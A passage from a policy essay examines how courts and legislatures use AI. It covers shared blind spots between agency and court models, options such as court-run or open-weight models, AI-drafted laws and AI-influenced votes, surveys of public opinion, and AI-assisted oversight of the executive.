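Suppose a benefits agency drafts 1,000 unlawful refusals in a year. Its AI checks every draft and misses 10% of the unlawful ones, so the agency corrects 900 and sends out 100. All 100 applicants go to court, where another AI looks for errors. It also misses 10% of unlawful refusals when the court tests it on a random sample.

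If the two systems fail independently, the court's AI misses 10% of the 100 refusals that reach it, so 10 of the original 1,000 (1%) get past both checks. If both systems fail on the same cases, the court's AI misses all 100, and 10% get past both. The court's AI then adds nothing, even though it caught nine out of ten errors in the test. If their failures partly overlap, the result falls in between, such as 4% if the court's AI misses 40 of the 100.

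A court that uses the same model as the agency should expect to make many of the same mistakes. Buying from a different company helps only if the two models have different weaknesses. When Grimmelmann and colleagues turned the divorce question into a multiple-choice question, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet both put more than 90% of their probability on option A, whether A was the first filing or the second. A judge who followed Newsom's advice to consult several models might have taken their agreement as confirmation. Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model from the same period, favoured the second filing in either position. This was one question put to old models, so we can't infer from it how often current models share mistakes.

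Using the same model as the court also lets the agency test each refusal before sending it out. An honest agency would use the results to correct unlawful refusals, but a dishonest one could keep the refusal and reword the reasons until the model no longer flagged a problem. Nearly every unlawful refusal that reached the court would then have already passed a check by the same model the court uses.

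### What courts could do, and what it would cost

| Remedy | Company sees the judge's queries | Maker's choices shape the answers | Executive cuts off access | Agency's AI has the same blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court-run access to several models | Contract can forbid it | Judges can compare models | Court can switch if others remain available | Helps if the models differ |
| A model the court builds | Court can keep queries in-house | Court controls some of the training | Very hard | Depends on what the court builds on |
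| A downloaded open-weight model | Court can keep queries in-house | Little help | Very hard | Helps if the agency's model differs |
| A different model from the agency's | No help | No help | Little help | Main benefit |

Ho and Martin propose a secure system, run by the judiciary, where judges could put the same question to several companies' models and compare the answers. It could start with public records only. Contracts with the companies would ban training on judges' queries, restrict company staff's access to them, and require notice of important changes to a model. Stanford runs a similar system for nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors. The models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month.

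That is cheap for what it offers and seems the best place for most courts to start. Its main weakness is that the models still run on companies' computers, so an order like the one in June would remove a model from the court's system too, and the court would have to rely on whichever models remained.

Sticking with familiar legal databases would not solve the problem, since their AI tools also come from vendors, and those tools may also be worse. When researchers asked for a list of all federal crimes, Westlaw's tool found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research, and it invented 121.

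South Korea's Supreme Court is developing its own language model for sentencing, trained on internal court data, at a cost of more than $7 million. If Stanford's models cost $50,000 a month, $7 million would pay for them for more than eleven years, excluding the cost of engineers. Ho and Martin think a project like South Korea's is probably beyond American courts, which have trouble with basic document management. A model trained on a court's own records could also repeat that court's old mistakes, without any outside company being at fault. If judges have punished one group too harshly for years, the model may learn to do the same.

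A cheaper way to keep control is to download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. This is useful to a court that fears losing access, though worrying when a criminal has the copy. The copy also stays the same until the court replaces it, so an appeal judge could put the same question to the same version years later.

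Courts would need computers and staff to run an open-weight model, and would usually give up some quality. Ho and Martin think the gap with the best closed models may be closing, and mention Kimi K3, a Chinese model. An American court might not want to depend on a Chinese company's training choices, even if the company could never see the court's queries. An open-weight model makes more sense as a backup that the court tests regularly than as its only tool.

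A court may do better with a weaker model if that model doesn't share the agency's blind spots. Suppose the agency's AI misses 10% of unlawful refusals, and the court can choose between two other models. Model A misses 8% of unlawful refusals overall, but 60% of the ones the agency's AI missed. Model B misses 15% overall, but only 20% of the ones the agency's AI missed. Model A would do better in an ordinary test, but 6% of unlawful refusals would get past both checks with A (0.10 × 0.60), compared with 2% with B (0.10 × 0.20).

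To find out which model is the better check, the court would need old refusals that people had carefully decided again, and it would have to run both the agency's model and its own candidates on them. The agency would therefore have to tell the court which model it uses and when that changes. It might object that dishonest applicants could use this information to trick its software, but the court could keep the model's name under seal.

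## Whether AI-assisted lawmaking is a different case

The benefits court can overturn the agency's unlawful refusals, but it has to apply the legislature's benefit rules. The legislature can change those rules. Suppose a member introduces a bill that requires an official to read an applicant's medical reports before the agency can refuse the claim. She takes most of the text from a charity, votes as her party asks, and never explains her vote. Many legislators would consider this normal, although a judge who worked this way would be in serious trouble.

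Judges need to form their own view of a case and sign only reasons they believe. These requirements don't easily apply to a legislator, who may lawfully vote for a bill because her party leader likes it. What she has to do herself depends on what gives her vote its authority.

### Where a legislature gets its authority

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) distinguishes two kinds of reason for letting someone make a decision. Outcome-related reasons favour whoever is likely to decide well, while process-related reasons favour whoever is entitled to decide, however good or bad the result. For example, a parent on a bus may decide whether to punish her child, but another passenger may not, even if the passenger would decide better.

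In politics, the main process-related reason is that everyone has an equal claim to a say, including people others think are wrong. Citizens disagree deeply about rights and justice but have to live under the same laws, so they need a procedure whose results they can all recognise as legitimate. Waldron was arguing that legislatures, not courts, should have the last word on rights. He wasn't thinking about AI, but his account is useful here because it doesn't depend on legislators being wiser than anyone else.

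Neither voting nor election is unique to legislatures. The US Supreme Court often settles disagreements by five votes to four, as *The Dignity of Legislation*, a review of Waldron's work in the London Review of Books, points out. Many American states elect their judges, and an elected president has democratic credentials too, as Waldron acknowledges. A legislature differs by bringing together many people who represent different places and opinions. They argue in public, and each has one vote. In *Legislation by Assembly*, Waldron (2000) describes the expectation that a large assembly should make the law as a sort of "constitutional instinct".

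Legislatures don't have to give formal reasons, but legislators do give reasons in debate, where their opponents can answer them. Even so, people often treat the lack of a formal requirement as a sign that courts take rights more seriously, a claim that came up in the debate *On Judicial Review* (Tribe, Waldron and Tushnet, 2005).

Most legislatures don't have to agree on a rationale for the laws they pass, but the European Union has to state the reasons for its legal acts under Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Those reasons appear in a preamble. If AI wrote the preamble, the EU's institutions could adopt a rationale that none of their members held, just as judges could by adopting an AI-drafted judgment.

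A legislator might use AI to draft a law, to decide how to vote on it, or to investigate the executive. She can delegate far more of the drafting than of the voting.

### Drafting the text

In June 2023 Ramiro Rosario, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, submitted an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. It protected residents from paying for stolen water meters. Rosario told nobody where the text came from, and the council passed it unanimously. He revealed his experiment a week after the ordinance became law, as Unbias the News' *Is AI becoming democracy's little helper?* recounts.

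If a judge had let software write a ruling without saying so, the losing party could have complained that the written reasons gave false assurance that someone had considered the case. An ordinance gives no such assurance, because the councillors could read every word they were enacting, and those words bind the city regardless of who or what wrote them. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, aren't sure that knowing would have made a difference to the councillors. Rosario should still have told them, because people who know that software wrote a bill can look for the mistakes software tends to make. Disclosure matters little for an ordinance about water meters, but it could matter a great deal for a tax code.

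Arizona state representative Alexander Kolodin used ChatGPT in 2024 to help draft part of the state's law on political deepfakes (realistic fake recordings), according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). How much this matters depends on which part of a law the AI helps draft. The definition of "deepfake", for example, determines which videos are illegal. If it covers every altered video, it might apply to a cartoonist who mocks the governor, and if it is too narrow, a forger can get around it by changing one detail. A legislator can let software word the definition, but she needs to decide for herself what it should cover.

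Unlike Kolodin, many legislators apparently don't disclose that they use AI. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a program to distinguish AI-written text from text that people wrote before modern chatbots existed, then ran it on 13,565 motions (proposals by members) from the Swedish parliament. In the 2025–26 session, 9.4% of motions contained at least one paragraph that the program classified as AI-written, compared with 1.7% in 2022–23. That is about 300 motions, according to Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026), and none included a disclosure of AI use.

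The program flagged about 1% of the motions from 2021–22, before ChatGPT's release, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the recent figure. It can't distinguish members who asked AI for a policy from those who asked for better grammar. The share was even higher in British written statements, about 15% in early 2026. But ministers make most of those statements, so that figure is better evidence about the executive than about Parliament.

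Legislators relied on other people's text long before AI. Their staff and official drafting offices write much of that text, and lobbyists supply model bills for free. Sanders and Schneier describe a study of American state legislatures which found that the legislatures with the fewest resources borrowed the most text from other states and lobbyists.

South Dakota has about 60 legislative staff, the fewest of any state, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026). Kent Roe, one of its 70 state representatives, also works full-time as a farmland appraiser. He uses the chatbot Grok to refine his bills, find similar laws in other states and run what he calls a "constitutional stress test". Nationwide, 44% of state legislative staff used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier.

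Without AI, a legislator like Roe might use a lobbyist's draft, so AI could make him less dependent on lobbyists. But an AI company's influence on a draft is harder to see than a lobbyist's, because people know that a lobbyist has a client. Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. That hardly matters for a bill on farmland values, but it would be a real concern if a legislature used Grok to draft rules on AI companies' liability.

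In South Dakota, every proposal also goes through the Legislative Research Council, whose lawyers check it before it joins the session's list of bills. The council's head, John McCullough, once asked an AI tool about an obscure legislative question and got an answer that cited a South Dakota law. When he pointed out that the law didn't exist, the tool produced an apology and attributed it to North Dakota, where it didn't exist either (Hult, 2026, *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern*). As a safeguard, Roe asks the same question ten times and trusts the answer if nine are very similar. This can catch random errors, but a model that has learned something false about South Dakota law may well repeat it all ten times.

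The council's review is a better safeguard, as long as the lawyers have time for it. If each of the 70 House members used AI to introduce five more bills, the same lawyers would have 350 more bills to check for AI's mistakes. Ryan Calo, a law professor interviewed by NPR, worries that legislators who depend on AI may never learn to write laws, which would leave them less able to notice a bad draft.

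Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, has proposed a constitutional amendment that would stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Members could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws, but a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human judgment in making it. Krell did not explain how anyone would prove that it had. Because elected members vote on every bill, a court could find that a human always made the decision, which would leave the amendment with no effect. Otherwise the court would have to investigate what members were thinking when they voted. American courts generally refuse to investigate even judges' thinking in this way, and a company that disliked a new law would have a strong incentive to demand such an investigation. The amendment has the right aim, but a rule requiring members to tell colleagues about AI drafting before the vote would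 be much easier to apply.

### Laws that leave the executive less discretion

Sanders and Schneier give a stronger reason for AI drafting than saving time: it could help legislatures write more detailed laws. When a law is vague, the executive decides what it means in practice. A detailed law moves those decisions back to the legislature, but most legislatures have too few people with the expertise to write one.

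Sanders and Schneier expect demand for detailed laws to grow in the United States. They cite a study of laws from 1993 to 2014 that found major laws were 65% more complex when different parties controlled Congress and the White House, presumably because Congress wanted to give a president from the other party less freedom. In 2024 the Supreme Court also overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, which gave agencies broad power to fill gaps in statutes. Congress now has to settle more questions itself or explicitly delegate them.

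AI can help with this because one model can draft rules on crop machinery as readily as on street lighting, and can keep track of a very long text. If an insurance bill lists the same disasters in twenty places but leaves out floods in one, software can find the gap. Such slips can be serious. In 2015 a mistake in four words of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, put coverage for more than 7 million people at risk.

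In the benefits example, a hurried member might write that the agency must give every claim "proper consideration". The agency could reply that its software already does that. With AI's help, she could instead draft rules that require an official to read every medical report, require each refusal to name the report it relies on, and make the agency start paying if it hasn't decided within 60 days. These rules apply however many claims the agency handles. They partly answer the oversight-lag argument, because the legislature doesn't have to keep pace with an agency if the law already limits what the agency can do.

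Better drafting won't help a legislature that doesn't want to decide. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that members of Congress often prefer vague laws because they leave the unpopular choices to someone else. Detailed rules can also become outdated, and each one gives the executive's lawyers another place to look for a loophole, perhaps with their own AI.

A more serious objection is that members may pass laws they don't understand. If nobody in the chamber knows what 400 pages of AI-drafted rules require, discretion has moved from the agency to whoever wrote the prompts, who might be an aide or a lobbyist, rather than to the members. Some of the choices may have come from the AI without any person deciding on them.

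Defenders of AI drafting can reply that legislators already vote for laws they haven't fully read. On 22 May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed President Trump's 1,116-page budget bill by one vote. Two sentences in it would have stopped state and local governments from regulating AI for ten years, and few people had noticed them, according to IVN's *California Lawmakers Push Back on Federal AI Regulation Ban* (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on 1 July, according to TCAI's *AI Legislative Update* (2025).

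Reading 1,116 pages at two minutes a page takes 37 hours, so probably not every member who voted for the bill knew what was in it. We can't infer from the Senate's vote how the House would have voted on the ban alone, because opponents had spent weeks campaigning against it by the time the Senate voted. But the House passed the bill by one vote, so a single supporter who found those two sentences and objected to them could have held up the whole bill.

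The budget bill shows that lawmakers' ignorance is an old problem, but that doesn't justify more of it. AI could make it worse by making a 3,000-page bill as easy to write as a 300-page one. It could also help members find the provisions that matter to them. A member could have asked a model to list every provision in the budget bill that limited her state's powers, and a good model would probably have found the AI ban within minutes. In Estonia, an AI tool made by a member of the public flagged a mistake in legislation that let online casinos avoid tax, costing about €2 million a month, according to *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The prime minister has since encouraged parliament to use AI to check bills.

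As with courts and agencies, the model that checks a bill should differ from the one that drafted it. People also need time to read the bill. State legislators and others got the ban on state AI laws removed from the budget bill because they had 40 days between the House and Senate votes to find it and object. Requiring the final text to be public for a week before any vote would help members understand a bill more than banning AI drafting would.

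Members can't be expected to master every clause, and they have always relied on colleagues on the relevant committee. Those colleagues are elected, belong to a known party and will lose other members' trust if they mislead them. A reasonable minimum is that some elected member can explain and defend each part of a bill. In February 2026 John Hughes, a South Dakota representative, told a committee that Roe had used Grok to make his property tax bill fit the state's existing system. Hughes was "astounded" by the result and joked that it made him sound as though he might make sense. The committee rejected the bill that morning.

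### Deciding how to vote

Legislators may take advice from anyone, and many follow their party on almost everything, so it may seem odd to object if one follows an AI's advice instead.

Suppose a chamber of 100 members is considering the benefits bill. Forty-five support it, 40 oppose it, and 15 are undecided. If the 15 vote according to their own districts' needs, nine vote for the bill and six against, so it passes by 54 to 46. But if all 15 ask the same chatbot and follow its recommendation to vote no, the bill fails by 55 to 45. A single chatbot's recommendation has then replaced the separate judgments of 15 members from very different districts. The chatbot might have recommended the opposite before its latest update.

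Voters know which party a candidate belongs to, often choose the candidate for that reason, and can punish the party at the next election. This makes a party leader who swings 15 votes different from a chatbot that does the same, because nobody voted for the chatbot. On Waldron's account, the bill's supporters should be able to accept defeat because their representatives had an equal say and lost to the representatives of other citizens, but in this case they lost to software. They could fairly ask the question Waldron attributes to someone shut out of a decision: "How dare they exclude my say".

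The chatbot's advice might have been good. Waldron takes outcomes seriously because a wrong decision about rights violates someone's rights, but he finds that outcome-related reasons don't clearly favour either courts or legislatures. A very capable AI might have a larger advantage over legislators than judges have, which would strengthen the argument for following it. But the members disagree about what a good outcome is. Some think that wrongly refusing a sick person is far worse than paying someone who doesn't qualify, while others want to protect taxpayers. An adviser who recommends a vote takes a side in that disagreement, which elections exist partly to settle.

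When legislators all follow the same advice, they also make less use of what a varied assembly knows. Waldron quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that people sometimes can't appreciate the plight of a group unless they belong to it, and adds that legislatures have structures of representation to encourage this understanding. A member whose district lost its only clinic knows why many of her constituents have no recent medical reports. She may notice that a bill about reading medical reports won't help them, even if the chatbot recommends it.

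So the member has to decide for herself how to vote, even if she does it by trusting her party. Nick Hoheisel, a Kansas representative who uses AI for research, told The Economist, "Your constituents aren't electing Claude or ChatGPT. They're electing you." A member can still use AI to find out how many people in her district claim the benefit, what the bill would cost, and what its critics think.

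The line is harder to draw when AI supplies the arguments. In February 2026 Al Novstrup, a South Dakota representative, spoke for a bill to expand access to ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine, two drugs that some people promote as COVID-19 treatments. He admitted that he wasn't qualified to judge, then read out parts of a summary by Google's Gemini. Senator Liz Larson complained to Hult that standards of rigour had fallen and that members weren't "even ashamed" to say they had just looked something up. She has a point, but Novstrup told his colleagues where the argument came from, so they could challenge it. They can't do that when a member privately follows a chatbot's advice.

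Members can also lose their equal say before the vote. Stokel-Walker reports that the Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and flag ones that may be meant to delay a bill. This saves staff reading time when there are thousands of amendments. But if the software groups a small party's serious proposal with fifty time-wasting ones, the Senate may never properly debate it. The party that proposed an amendment should be able to see how the software classified it and object.

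AI can be more useful for showing legislators what they disagree about. In *Strengthening democracy*, Koshy and Mordue (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini the final debates on three Canadian bills, about climate targets, forced labour in supply chains and online news, and asked it to identify the main themes and propose three conservative and three liberal policies for each bill. Some proposals matched the bill, while others added to it or conflicted with it, and some drew on arguments that had received little emphasis. No bill could have adopted all six proposals, so the differences between the proposals and the bills aren't evidence that parliament made mistakes. The tool was useful because it left people to choose between the proposals.

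### What voters think

Voters seem to distinguish between AI that helps politicians decide and AI that decides for them, but many dislike both. In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) report a November 2024 survey of people in Britain and Japan. Respondents rated how far they would support AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions, and AI or robots that make decisions for politicians, on a scale from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support).

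| | AI helps members decide | AI or robots decide for politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (990 people) | 2.12 | 1.40 |
| Japan (2,117 people) | 2.48 | 2.21 |

Almost half of the British respondents gave no support to AI that only helps members of parliament, and nearly four in five completely rejected letting it decide. British graduates were more supportive than others of AI help but less supportive of letting AI make decisions. The survey is two years old, and many more people have used AI since. It also measures only perceived legitimacy. But a legislature that relied heavily on AI without telling anyone would risk losing public trust. NPR reported that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, faced a backlash in October 2026 just for citing Gemini in support of a decision about who could attend cabinet meetings.

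Elections give similar results. AI candidates in several countries, including New Zealand, Denmark and Japan, attracted more attention from the media than from voters, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, support for an "AI mayor" fell in later elections.

People may respond better when AI helps them understand each other. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 181 people voted on disputed policies such as a $30 minimum wage. An AI interviewed some of them about their experiences, and some could explore a display of other participants' experiences. Seeing the display made the collective decision seem more legitimate, even to people on the losing side. The participants were ordinary people with little at stake, so a real legislature might not get the same result. Still, the AI helped with the part of lawmaking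 that Waldron cares about most, because it gave people a better idea of whom they disagreed with and left the voting to them.

### Investigating the executive

AI is easiest to justify when legislators use it to investigate. A committee that asks an agency about a suspicious payment hasn't decided anything yet, and the agency can answer. The committee can therefore use leads from AI even if they are often wrong, as long as someone checks them before the committee acts.

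Suppose an agency makes 200,000 payments to contractors in a year, of which 200 break the terms of the contract. A committee has four investigators, and each can check ten payments a day. If they pick 600 payments at random, they need 15 days and will find fewer than one bad payment on average. If software instead compares every payment with its contract and flags 600, of which 150 are bad, the investigators will find those 150 in the same 15 days, and the committee can question the head of the agency about each one. The 450 false alarms take up the investigators' time but harm nobody.

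Small legislatures already use AI in similar ways. According to Unbias the News, Chile's parliament says it uses CAMINAR-A to monitor budget spending down to individual receipts. Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, uses AI to check lobbyists' claims during committee hearings and told The Economist that she had caught some of them lying. She could check officials' claims in the same way. In South Dakota, Senator Amber Hulse had two days to find out how other states treat people who fail to report a suicide threat. She used AI summaries to work out where to look, and her research helped a colleague amend his bill.

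In *AI integration in lawmaking requires a parliamentary change process*, Franklin De Vrieze points out that executives often adopt AI early while legislatures fall behind in scrutinising it. He also argues that an AI's output can't legitimately inform scrutiny unless members and their staff can find out how the AI reached its conclusion. That seems too strict when the output is only used as a lead. An anonymous tip can justify an inquiry even if nobody knows how the caller found out, because the committee will rely on documents such as contracts and receipts, not on the tip. His rule makes more sense for conclusions. A committee that cuts an agency's budget should be able to point to evidence its members can examine, not just to the fact that software flagged a problem.

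The member therefore has to choose what to investigate, check the evidence before making an accusation, and decide what to do about it. Checking is easy to skip in a live hearing. If Priestley's software had invented a statistic, she could have publicly accused an honest witness of lying. A witness can reply on the spot, but more people may hear the accusation than the reply.

AI can't help with records the agency refuses to hand over. A committee can demand them, summon officials and threaten the agency's funding, but only if enough members are willing, and a majority from the president's party often isn't. Minority members usually can't compel answers, but they can still use AI to search public spending records, find the payment that broke the contract, and ask about it in a hearing with reporters present.
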